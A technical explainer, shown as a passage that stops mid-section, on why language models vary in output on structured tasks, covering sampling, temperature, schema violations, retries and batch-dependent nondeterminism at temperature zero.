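# Reducing output variance in language models on structured tasks: deterministic decoding, schema constraints and their failures

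## How a language model produces a structured output, and what can vary

A language model takes in a text and writes a continuation, one small piece at a time. Small differences in wording rarely matter when a person reads the reply, as with a chatbot, but they can matter when other software uses it. For example, a help desk can send each incoming message to a model and get back the name of the team that should handle it, and an accounting system can send an invoice and get back a record with a date and an amount. The software can only use a reply in the agreed form, and the people who run it usually want the same reply whenever the same message comes in. By default, a language model guarantees neither. Output variance is how much the replies to the same request differ. Developers reduce it mainly by removing chance from the model's choice of words and by blocking replies that lack the agreed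 form.

### Structured tasks

A structured task requires an answer in a form that a program can read. The schema formally describes that form. Developers most often write it in JSON Schema, a standard for describing records in JSON, the text format that many programs use to exchange data. An output that the schema does not allow is out-of-schema, even if its meaning is right.

The simplest structured task asks for one label from a fixed list. In an example from the software company dottxt's documentation, a customer complains of a double charge on a card, and the model has to choose among "billing", "technical", "account" and "shipping". A JSON record has several fields to fill. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs*, the model is given a sentence about Alice and Bob going to a science fair on Friday and has to return an event with a name, a date and a list of participants.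 A tool call is a request the model writes for another program to do something. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a hotel search that takes a city, a check-in date and a number of guests from 1 to 4, so a call for five guests or a call without a city is out-of-schema.

Small differences in output matter most in tool calls. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently across runs, describes a support system that can either look up an order or escalate the case to a human. The two calls differ by a few words of JSON, but they lead to different treatment for the customer.

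For example, a help desk labels each ticket "billing", "bug" or "account". A customer writes, "Your payment page froze and took my money twice." The help desk sends the model a prompt containing this message and an instruction to answer with one of the three labels. The right answer is "billing", because the help desk's rule is that disputes about money go to billing.

### From scores to a written answer

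A model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The same word can be a different token when it is capitalized or has a space in front of it, so "billing" and "Billing" are separate options for the model.

The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be negative and they do not add up to anything in particular, so a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

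$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which for now equals 1.

Suppose that for the ticket the model gives "billing" a score of 2.44, "payment" 2.01, "bug" 1.25, "Billing" 0.41 and "account" 0. Raising $e$ to each score gives about 11.5, 7.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 1, which add up to 25. Dividing by 25 gives the next-token probabilities:

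- "billing" 0.46
- "payment" 0.30
- "bug" 0.14
- "Billing" 0.06
- "account" 0.04

The example uses invented numbers, treats each label as one token and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Two of the five tokens, "payment" and "Billing", are outside the schema and have a combined probability of 0.36.

The model only computes the probabilities. Separate code, the decoder, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new scores for the longer text. This loop repeats until the reply is complete. A one-token label needs a single pass, whereas a JSON record may need dozens, and each pick changes the scores for all later picks. The ticket schema allows only three answers, but the number of possible replies grows very quickly with length. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ different sequences of 20 tokens.

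Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "billing", while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. In practice, the decoder samples by laying the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and generating a pseudo-random number in that range. A number below 0.46 gives "billing", a number from 0.46 up to 0.76 gives "payment", and so on.

Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. Dividing the scores by a small $T$ stretches the gaps between them and concentrates probability on the leading token, while a large $T$ flattens the distribution. For the ticket, rounded to two decimals:

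| Temperature | "billing" | "payment" | "bug" | "Billing" | "account" | Total outside the schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

Even at a temperature of 0.2, the model answers "payment" about one time in ten. Lowering the temperature reduces out-of-schema outputs here only because the most likely token is valid. If "payment" were the most likely token, lowering the temperature would make such outputs more common. The formula would divide by zero at $T = 0$, so software that offers a temperature of zero usually switches to greedy decoding.

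Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total $p$, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws from the set. With $p = 0.7$, it keeps "billing" at 0.61 and "payment" at 0.39 for the ticket. This removes two valid labels and keeps an invalid one, because top-p selects tokens by probability, regardless of the schema.

Developers cannot always choose the temperature or top-p. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores both. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini at its default temperature of 1 because it accepts no other value.

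### Three sources of variance

Random sampling is the most obvious reason for two runs to differ, and in principle the easiest to remove. Greedy decoding doesn't sample at all. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random sequence, keeps the sampling but makes it repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small older model, which generate the same tokens when they sample with the same seed on matched software.

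Some variance remains at temperature zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports tests in which models that grade other models' answers were given the same question repeatedly. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, whose verdicts still changed on 7 of the 29 questions. Sampling cannot explain these remaining changes. The likely cause is that servers process requests in groups and round intermediate results, which can shift the token scores slightly from run to run.

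The third source of variation is the wording of the prompt, which affects the output when someone edits the instruction but not when a developer reruns the same request. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested small open models at temperature zero with ten versions of each kind of prompt. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 2–3% on average across prompts that stated the task and the possible answers clearly, and by 20–30% across minimal prompts. With minimal prompts, the label tokens often had probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-31}$, so tiny differences determined which label the model chose. On one news-sorting dataset, however, clear instructions gave lower accuracy than minimal prompts for every model. Adding two worked examples per label to the prompt helped most consistently.

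How much each source of variance contributes depends on the task. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each. Differences between prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and differences between runs of the same prompt explained about 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4% and repeated runs 34%. Most of the remaining variance came from the choice of model. The study used each provider's default settings, so its figure for repeated runs combines sampling with any differences in computation. These proportions probably do not carry over to labelling tickets, where the range of answers is far narrower, but the study's design does, because separating the two effects requires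 both varying the prompt and repeating each one.

### The agreement rate

The agreement rate is the chance that two runs of the same request give the same answer. If the runs are independent, both give answer $i$ with probability $p_i \times p_i$, so the rate is the sum of the squared probabilities:

$$A = \sum_i p_i^2$$

For the ticket, the probability that two runs at temperature 1 agree is $0.46^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.14^2 + 0.06^2 + 0.04^2 = 0.33$. It falls to 0.24 at temperature 2 and rises to 0.81 at temperature 0.2.

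A developer who cannot see the probabilities can estimate the rate at which two runs agree by running the request several times and calculating the share of pairs that match. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) did this in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, which tests models that turn written software requirements into logical formulas. They ran each request five times, which gives ten pairs. Suppose five runs on the ticket return "billing" three times, "payment" once and "bug" once. Three of the ten pairs agree, so the estimate is 0.30. Adding the squares of the observed shares would give 0.44, which is too high because it also counts each run as agreeing with itself.

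Both calculations depend on what counts as the same answer. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) propose in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that two outputs be treated as equivalent if they match on every property that the next step of the process uses. If the help desk's software converts every label to lower case, "Billing" and "billing" become one answer with probability 0.52 and the agreement rate rises to 0.38, although the model has not changed.

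Published consistency figures also use different formulas, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one it uses. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measure total agreement, which requires all runs to match, and report it separately for the raw text and for the answer extracted from it. Cui and Alexander measure the share of runs that match the most common output. For the ticket at temperature 1, total agreement over ten runs would be about 0.0004, while the most common output would have a share of 0.46.

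### Repeatable, valid, correct and varied

A high agreement rate is evidence only that an output is repeatable, not that it is valid or correct. Under greedy decoding, the ticket gets "billing" on every run, barring differences in the computation. That output is also valid, because the schema allows it, and correct, because the help desk sends money disputes to billing. If the probabilities of "billing" and "payment" were swapped, greedy decoding would return "payment" every time, which is invalid even though a human reader would know what it meant.

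An output's correctness can change even when the model does not. Suppose the help desk decides to file tickets by cause, so that a frozen payment page counts as a bug. With the original probabilities, greedy decoding still returns "billing" on every run, which fits the schema but is now wrong. Taking a vote over many sampled runs would not help, because "billing" would nearly always win. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) introduces a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. This is the agreement rate computed over the wrong answers alone, and it is 0.41 for the ticket under the new rule. A vote can discard scattered wrong answers, but it confirms the error when they concentrate on one value.

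Valid JSON often contains wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all the models could produce valid JSON, but the best of them got 83.0% of the values right when the source was text, 67.2% when it was an image and 23.7% when it was audio.

Valid outputs may also not be repeatable. Cui and Alexander asked six models to analyse a set of Canadian government appointments, with ten runs for each combination of model, prompt style and temperature. The output files nearly always had the required columns and data types, but the estimates differed between runs, sometimes even at temperature zero. Across the whole experiment, the slope of the fitted line was positive in some cases and negative in others.

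Variety is the range of different acceptable answers that a model gives. The ticket has one right label, so variety has no value in labelling it. Variety matters if the help desk asks the same model to write twenty made-up tickets for testing the system, because twenty copies of one ticket would be useless. Runs can disagree without adding variety. On the original ticket they match only a third of the time, but "billing", "payment" and "Billing" hold 0.82 of the probability and mean much the same thing. Varied output can also be repeatable. If the help desk generates each test ticket with a different seed and records the seeds, it gets a varied set and can reproduce every ticket under matched conditions.

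## Why models produce outputs that the schema does not allow

For the ticket about the frozen payment page, the model assigns a combined probability of 0.36 to "payment" and "Billing", even though the prompt lists the three allowed labels. The list does not stop the decoder from picking something else, because the decoder still chooses from the whole vocabulary. Which invalid outputs become likely depends on what the model learned in training and on how well the schema fits the task.

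### A schema in the prompt only shifts probabilities

A model processes a schema in its prompt like any other text. The schema changes the scores of the next tokens, usually in the right direction, but the softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero. Suppose a firmer instruction lowers the scores of the invalid labels "payment" and "Billing" by 3 each and leaves the other scores unchanged. Their combined probability falls from 0.36 to about 0.03. If the instruction lowers them by 6, it falls to about 0.0014, and a help desk that samples 10,000 such tickets a day would still get about 14 invalid labels. Greedy decoding avoids these unlikely errors, but it still outputs an invalid token when that token is the most probable one.

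### Synonyms, spellings and capitals

Models learn from text in which people name the same thing in many ways. "Payment", "Billing" and "billing issue" would all be reasonable names for the help desk's category, but the software compares strings character by character and recognizes only "billing". Labels vary in the same way whenever models choose their own wording. *LabelMate* (2026), a system that labels software issue reports, collected free-form labels for 13,210 reports from three models, then had to convert them to lower case and replace hyphens and underscores with spaces to remove duplicates.

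Training on the exact labels reduces invalid outputs but does not eliminate them. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, Kasliwal and Singh (2026) fine-tuned three models at eBay to sort messages between buyers and sellers into 112 topics. On 39,172 test messages, the smallest model wrote a label from outside the list in 0.11% of cases and the largest in 0.26%, so greater size did not help. Most of the invented labels were plausible combinations of a familiar subject and a familiar ending, such as "shipping-issue" and "return-issue". eBay's system handles about 250 requests a second, so if traffic were steady and the largest model's test rate held in use, it would produce some 55,000 invalid answers a day.

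### Answers that have no place in the schema

Sometimes no output that the schema allows is correct. If a customer asks, "Do you have an office in Lisbon?" and the only allowed labels are "billing", "bug" and "account", the model can either pick a wrong label or write something accurate but out-of-schema, such as "general question". The same problem occurs in records when the source has no value for a required field. If a meeting note mentions a task but no deadline, and the schema requires a date, the model has to make one up or break the schema.

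Long lists of allowed answers leave more inputs without a correct option than their designers expect. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the main object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 classes. People rechecked 31,250 of the images and found that 4.3% showed nothing on the list. Models also answered from outside the list more often as it grew, and almost never did so with only four choices.

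### Introductions, code fences and backslashes

Developers train chat models to write for people, who like a short introduction, an explanation and neat formatting. A program that expects bare JSON fails if the output starts with "Sure, here is the record:" or contains a code fence, the row of three backticks that chat models put before and after code so that it displays well.

In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,319 school-level arithmetic problems and asked for a JSON object with two keys, "reasoning" and "answer". Google's Gemma 2 9B put a code fence around every reply, so none of its output was valid JSON, although 88.4% of the answers inside were right. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the same, and 95.7% of its answers were right. These failures are partly due to strict parsing, since a line of code can strip the fences.

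Backslashes are harder to repair. On a set of advanced mathematics problems, the prompt suggested LaTeX, which writes a square root with \sqrt. In JSON, a backslash begins a special code, and \s is not a valid code, so the parser rejects the whole record. Only 47.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies were valid. Other LaTeX commands cause a worse error because the parser accepts them but misreads them. It reads the \f in \frac as an invisible control character and leaves "rac" as text, so the record is valid but the fraction is corrupted.

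Small models may also perform a different task from the one requested. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025), models had to answer "hyp1" or "hyp2" to identify which of two sentences contained an invented detail. The EuroLLM models sometimes translated or paraphrased the source sentence instead.

### Invented keys, tool names and arguments

A model trained on thousands of flight-booking tools is strongly biased toward the names such tools usually have. If a company names its own tool "trip_reservation", the model may still call "book_flight". Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this on about 1,000 requests by renaming the correct tool without changing its function. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose a wrong or non-existent tool on 3.9% of requests before the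 renaming and 19.6% after. For Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, the rate rose from 4.9% to 26.7%. These figures overstate out-of-schema calls because they include calls to listed tools that did the wrong thing. The models ran with their reasoning mode switched off.

To find out where the wrong names came from, Qi and colleagues removed the list of tools from the prompt and asked six open models for a tool call ten times per request. On average, the most common tool name appeared in 61% to 78% of the samples, so the models favored particular names even without a schema. The researchers then sorted the requests by the strength of this preference. For Llama 3.1 8B, when the real tool's name differed from the preferred one, the error rate rose from 18.3% in the fifth of requests with the weakest preference to 79.0% in the fifth with the strongest. When the names matched, it was around 5%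 in every fifth.

The same pattern held for argument names, where every error counted was a schema violation. Among requests with the strongest preferences, Llama 3.1 8B used argument names that the schema did not define in 35.0% of calls when the developer's names differed from the expected ones, against 3.5% when they matched. Conflict between the model's preferences and the schema seems to me the best-supported of the causes covered here, since the errors increase steadily with the strength of the preference and are rare when there is no conflict.

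Whether an invented value violates the schema depends on how strictly the developer defined the schema. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory analytics system whose tools accepted any text as an identifier. When asked about a bonding station, the model queried "BOND-1", which did not exist. The database returned no rows, and the model reported that the station had no failures, although the real bonding station had the worst record on the line that week. Across 72 tool calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. All of these calls were valid under the schema. If the schema had listed the real stations, invented ones would have violated it, and a simple check would have caught them.

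### Long and nested schemas

A JSON record has to open and close its brackets in the right order, include every required key and give each value the right type. A longer or more nested schema gives the model more of these conditions to meet at once. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks, from simple objects to nested records, under greedy decoding. Between 78.6% and 100% of the outputs were valid. The typical faults were missing fields and values of the wrong type. On a receipt, two models wrote the price as the text "4.98" or "$4.98", where the schema required a number.

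### How small errors add up

One invalid token is enough to spoil a record. If each token is acceptable with probability $q$ and errors are independent, a record of $n$ tokens is valid with probability

$$P(\text{valid}) = q^n$$

With 99.9% reliability per token, a 500-token record is valid with probability $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$.

| Record length | 99% per token | 99.9% per token | 99.99% per token |
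|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 tokens | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 2,000 tokens | 0% | 14% | 82% |

For 99% of 500-token records to be valid, the model can make only about one error per 50,000 tokens. Errors compound in the same way across chains of tool calls. Narasimhan (2026) points out in *Less Is More* that four steps that are each 90% reliable all succeed only about 66% of the time.

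Real errors are not independent. The risk is concentrated at a few points in the record. Once a model has written the first half of a key, the rest is nearly certain, but the first token of the reply (a bracket or a code fence) and the first character of a price (a digit or a quotation mark) are not. Errors also recur on the same requests. When Chavan repeated the tests at three temperatures with three samples each, the same failures came back. A validity of 92.9% on 14 tasks therefore means that one task failed, probably every time, not that each task fails 7% of the time.

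When errors cluster, more records are valid than if the same number of errors occurred independently. An error rate of 0.1% per token gives an average of half an error per 500-token record. If the errors come five at a time in one record out of ten, the average is the same but 90% of the records are valid. The formula that assumes independent errors shows why long records need very high reliability, but it is a poor forecast for any particular system. Developers can get a better estimate by measuring validity on their own requests, separately for each type of request.

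### Clearer prompts and worked examples

The easiest remedy is to address the specific error in the prompt. When the prompt told Gemma 2 to output only a raw JSON object without code blocks, the share of validation problems with a valid and correct answer rose from zero to about 80%. Llama made errors with backslashes, and a prompt that asked for plain text such as "3/4" and "sqrt(5)" raised its valid output from 47.4% to 77.9%.

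These instructions came from an automatic system in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the failed outputs and rewrote the prompt. After a few rounds, the three small models averaged 84–87% valid and correct answers on the arithmetic problems, and GPT-4o averaged 95.2%. When Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model, rewrote the prompt for Llama, the average was 61.0% and the results varied widely between runs. The original prompt had scored 0% with Gemma, 44% with Llama and 74% with Qwen 2.5 7B. A prompt's success with one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work with another, and a developer who changes models has to look at the failures again.

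Worked examples usually help, as Pecher and colleagues found for labelling, but they can make small models produce more unusable outputs. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, asked models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to sort security threats into six categories. Examples raised the average scores of the 8-billion-parameter models by 9 to 17 points under greedy decoding. With one 1-billion-parameter model, they raised the share of unusable outputs from 10% to 70% under sampling. The examples marked each category with an X or an O, while the instruction asked for a list of categories, and this mismatch may have contributed. The test had only six threats, so the exact figures mean little.

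### An "other" option and mapping to the nearest label

If the help desk adds "other" to its labels, the question about Lisbon has a valid answer. For records, the equivalent is to allow null, JSON's value for missing data. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) includes a schema for meeting notes that allows null for a task's due date or owner if the notes do not give one.

Models rarely decline to answer unless the schema includes a way to do so. In the security study, Pourhanifeh and colleagues found that no model stated that it could not decide. Some replies were blank or contained only the word "none", which counted as invalid. If the schema includes an "other" label, the model can also use it for difficult tickets that do belong in another category, and the help desk then has to sort these by hand. None of the studies discussed here measured how often that happens.

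Another approach is to keep the list of valid labels unchanged and repair the answer afterwards. The software converts the invalid label and all the valid ones to vectors that represent their meaning, then picks the closest valid one. eBay's system does this with common invented labels and discards rarer ones. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026) labels personal data in web traffic. Its validator accepts the closest label only if the similarity is above a threshold, and otherwise rejects the label or asks the model again.

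The threshold matters because the closest label is often wrong. When Kisel and colleagues mapped the out-of-list answers of the image model Qwen3-VL to the nearest class, 38.75% ended up correct. This raised the model's overall accuracy from 71.4%, when all of these answers were counted as wrong, to 74.4%. But the other 61% became valid labels that were still wrong, and these are harder to detect in a later step than invalid ones.

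### Fine-tuning

Developers can also train the model on the format. When OpenAI introduced schema enforcement in August 2024, it reported results on its own test of complex JSON schemas. The older gpt-4-0613 followed the schema less than 40% of the time, while a new version of GPT-4o, trained to understand complex schemas, reached 93%. OpenAI considered this too low for dependable applications and added constrained decoding, which raised the score to 100%. Models have improved since, and nearly all of those in *The Structured Output Benchmark* could produce valid JSON. But training, like prompting, only shifts probabilities, so invalid output remains possible.

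For a fixed set of labels, fine-tuning a small model can work better than prompting a large one. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 3.7 and 3.3 points higher on two datasets than Claude Opus 4.6 with five examples in the prompt. Replies the parser could not read counted as wrong, so the gap combines format and content errors.

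Fine-tuning is less reliable when the schema changes. Qi and colleagues tested five published methods for reducing tool errors, three of which retrain the model. All five reduced errors on the tools they had been tuned on but increased them when the tools were renamed. Gorilla, for example, cut Llama 3.1 8B's selection errors from 22.7% to 13.2% on the original tools but raised them from 50.4% to 58.9% on the renamed ones. The methods had strengthened the model's existing preferences. The researchers' own method detects a conflict between preference and schema inside the model, then gives the supplied tool definitions more weight. It reduced errors on the renamed tools to 8.6%, but it needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models do not have.

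### Validate and retry

The last common remedy is to check each output against the schema and retry if it fails. On the original ticket at temperature 1, an attempt is invalid with probability 0.36, so three independent attempts all fail with probability $0.36^3$, or about 0.05. If the help desk retried until it got a valid label, it would need an average of 1.6 requests per ticket.

That calculation assumes that each attempt is a new draw. Under greedy decoding, repeating a request mostly returns the same invalid output, so a retry has to change the request, usually by adding the error message to the prompt. Even then, the retry may fail if the model gets that request wrong systematically. Narasimhan had models fill in a JSON record describing a search of program code, with up to three attempts and the error message fed back. The two models with 70 billion parameters or more always produced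 a usable record, but the two with 7 or 8 billion did so in only 65% and 53% of trials. Even with usable records, the large models' searches returned the correct result in only 55% to 58% of trials.

A retry also happens only if the error is detected. A validator will catch an unknown key or a missing field, but not a made-up station number in a field that accepts any text. According to *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), agents often corrected a wrong choice of tool, but after a call with wrong arguments they tended to accept the response and continue. Wrong tool choices lowered the task completion rate by less than 8%, while most kinds of argument error lowered it by more than 12%.

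## Deterministic decoding, and why temperature zero still varies

Developers who want the same answer every time usually start by setting the temperature to zero. The model then picks the most probable token at each step instead of sampling at random, even if that token is invalid. On most servers, the output can still vary because the probabilities shift slightly from run to run.

### What a low temperature does

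Dividing the scores by the temperature has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2. For the ticket about the frozen payment page, "billing" goes from 0.46 to $0.46^2 = 0.212$ and "payment" from 0.30 to $0.30^2 = 0.090$. The squares of all five probabilities sum to 0.326, so after rescaling "billing" has 0.65 and "payment" 0.28. The chance that two runs agree rises from 0.33 to 0.50.

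Lowering the temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, but it widens the gaps between their probabilities. "Billing" is about 1.5 times as probable as "payment" at temperature 1, 2.4 times at 0.5 and more than 8 times at 0.2. A low temperature helps less when the probabilities are close to begin with. If "billing" had a probability of 0.40 and "payment" 0.39 at temperature 1, "billing" would be only 1.13 times as probable at 0.2, and two runs would still disagree about half the time.

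Greedy decoding is the limiting case, so each ticket is either always right or always wrong. Suppose 100 tickets all have the original probabilities, and the right label is "billing" for 80 of them and "bug" for the other 20. Greedy decoding labels 80 correctly, while sampling at temperature 1 gets only about 40, which is a good reason to prefer greedy decoding for labels. But the 20 errors are the same on every run, and nothing in the output distinguishes them from the correct labels.

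### Greedy decoding can miss the most probable record

Greedy decoding always returns the most probable answer when the answer is a one-token label, but it may miss the most probable longer output because it selects each token without accounting for the tokens that follow.

Suppose the help desk wants two fields, a category and a priority, and a customer writes that the app crashed during a payment. The model gives "billing" a probability of 0.45, "bug" 0.40 and "account" 0.15. After "billing", the priority "high" has 0.4, and "normal" and "low" have 0.3 each. After "bug", "high" has 0.9 and the others have 0.05 each. Greedy decoding picks "billing" and then "high", a record with probability $0.45 \times 0.4 = 0.18$. The record "bug, high" has probability $0.40 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, so for this message greedy decoding always returns a record half as probable as the most probable one.

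Lowering the temperature in steps gives an odd pattern:

| Temperature | "billing, high" | "bug, high" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The model returns the most probable record more often at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, but never at 0. This is because lowering the temperature sharpens each token choice separately, not the distribution over whole records.

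Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several unfinished outputs at each step and extending all of them. Here, keeping the best two is enough to find "bug, high". It takes more computation, and the more probable record it finds may still be wrong.

### Majority voting

Instead of lowering the temperature, a developer can sample several replies and take the most common one. For the original ticket at temperature 1, a single sample is "billing" with probability 0.46. With ties broken at random, a vote returns "billing" with probability 0.59 over 5 samples, about 0.82 over 25 and about 0.97 over 100. Greedy decoding returns "billing" in one request. For a one-token answer, voting therefore uses many samples to approximate greedy decoding, and mainly makes sense when the developer cannot set the temperature.

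For longer outputs, voting can give a different and sometimes better result than greedy decoding. On the crash ticket, a vote over many whole records returns "bug, high", which greedy decoding misses. Voting on each field separately returns "billing, high" again, because "billing" beats "bug" by 0.45 to 0.40 and "high" wins the priority. Field-by-field voting can even return a combination that no single sample contained.

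Voting also helps when a model reasons before it answers, because different chains of reasoning can reach the same answer. A vote combines the answers from many chains, whereas greedy decoding follows only one. But when wrong answers concentrate on one value, as they do for the ticket under the help desk's new rule, taking more votes doesn't correct the error.

### Why the order of additions matters

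Everything so far assumes that the model computes the same probabilities each time. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round, and the rounding error depends on the order in which they add numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example that keeps only three significant digits. Adding 1230 and 23.4 gives 1253.4, which rounds to 1250, so part of the smaller number is lost. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. When the company added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

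A language model computes each score from many additions, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits among its cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of four values, $a$ to $d$, to show how this split can change. If this sum is the only work, the GPU gives half of it to each of two cores and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If there are four such sums, each core takes whole sums and adds the values one after another. Both methods give the same result in exact arithmetic, but the computed results can differ in the last digits.

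Servers process many requests together in a batch, adding new requests and removing finished ones between tokens, so the batch size depends on other people's requests. A request sent at a busy moment runs in a larger batch than the same request sent at night, and its scores may differ slightly. No data passes between the requests, but the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. Standard GPU code lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's result doesn't depend on which other requests share its batch.

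The batch explanation has better support than the common view that outputs vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. Fixing the order of operations for all batch sizes made the differences disappear. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines disputes this. It ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data with identical results, and notes that a model's calculations normally include no operation in which the finishing order matters.

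### Eighty answers to one question

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that. When the company repeated the test with code that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

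The fix made the server slower. Generating 1,000 short replies with the smaller Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds by default, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after the company improved one part of it. The developers had not tried hard to optimize the code.

Rounding rarely changes a token, but one change usually alters the rest of the text, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated replies to 350 requests with Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then on a server handling six requests a second. The two versions of a reply usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, they matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

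A one-token label has far fewer chances to change than a page of text. This advantage disappears if the model reasons first, because a changed token anywhere in the reasoning can lead to a different label.

### Near-ties and numerical precision

A small rounding difference changes a greedy choice only if the two leading tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs on the same question. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model chose "have" instead. For the original ticket, "billing" leads "payment" by 0.43 in score, a comfortable margin. If their probabilities were 0.40 and 0.39, the lead would be only 0.025, and the label could flip from run to run. When a help desk's labels change at temperature zero, most of the changes are therefore likely to be on ambiguous tickets.

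Yuan and colleagues also tested how much the number format matters. Most models run in BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits, 7 of them for its digits. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses 10 for the digits, and FP32 uses 23 of its 32 bits. Both 16-bit formats round 1.00012 to 1. The researchers ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

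On a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9.15 percentage points with BF16, 5.74 with FP16 and zero with FP32. Each problem counts for 3.3 points, so the BF16 figure corresponds to fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of this model's answers differed in wording between configurations under BF16, but accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point. Under FP32, 2.2% of the answers differed. The models that did not reason at length varied less.

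FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of answers differed. Higher precision shrinks the rounding errors, so fewer near-ties flip, but the order of additions can still vary, so it cannot guarantee identical outputs. These tests also varied the hardware, which a developer with a single server would not do.

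### Which probabilities move most

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities directly by running exam questions through four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, 50 times each, alongside other randomly chosen questions. They compared only the text before the replies diverged, so that every token had the same preceding text. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. The probabilities of about 90% of the tokens they tracked varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, mainly because most candidates have a probability near zero. About 1% varied by as much as 5%.

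The softmax explains the pattern. Rounding shifted the scores by similar amounts everywhere, but the effect of a shift on the probability is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1-p)$$

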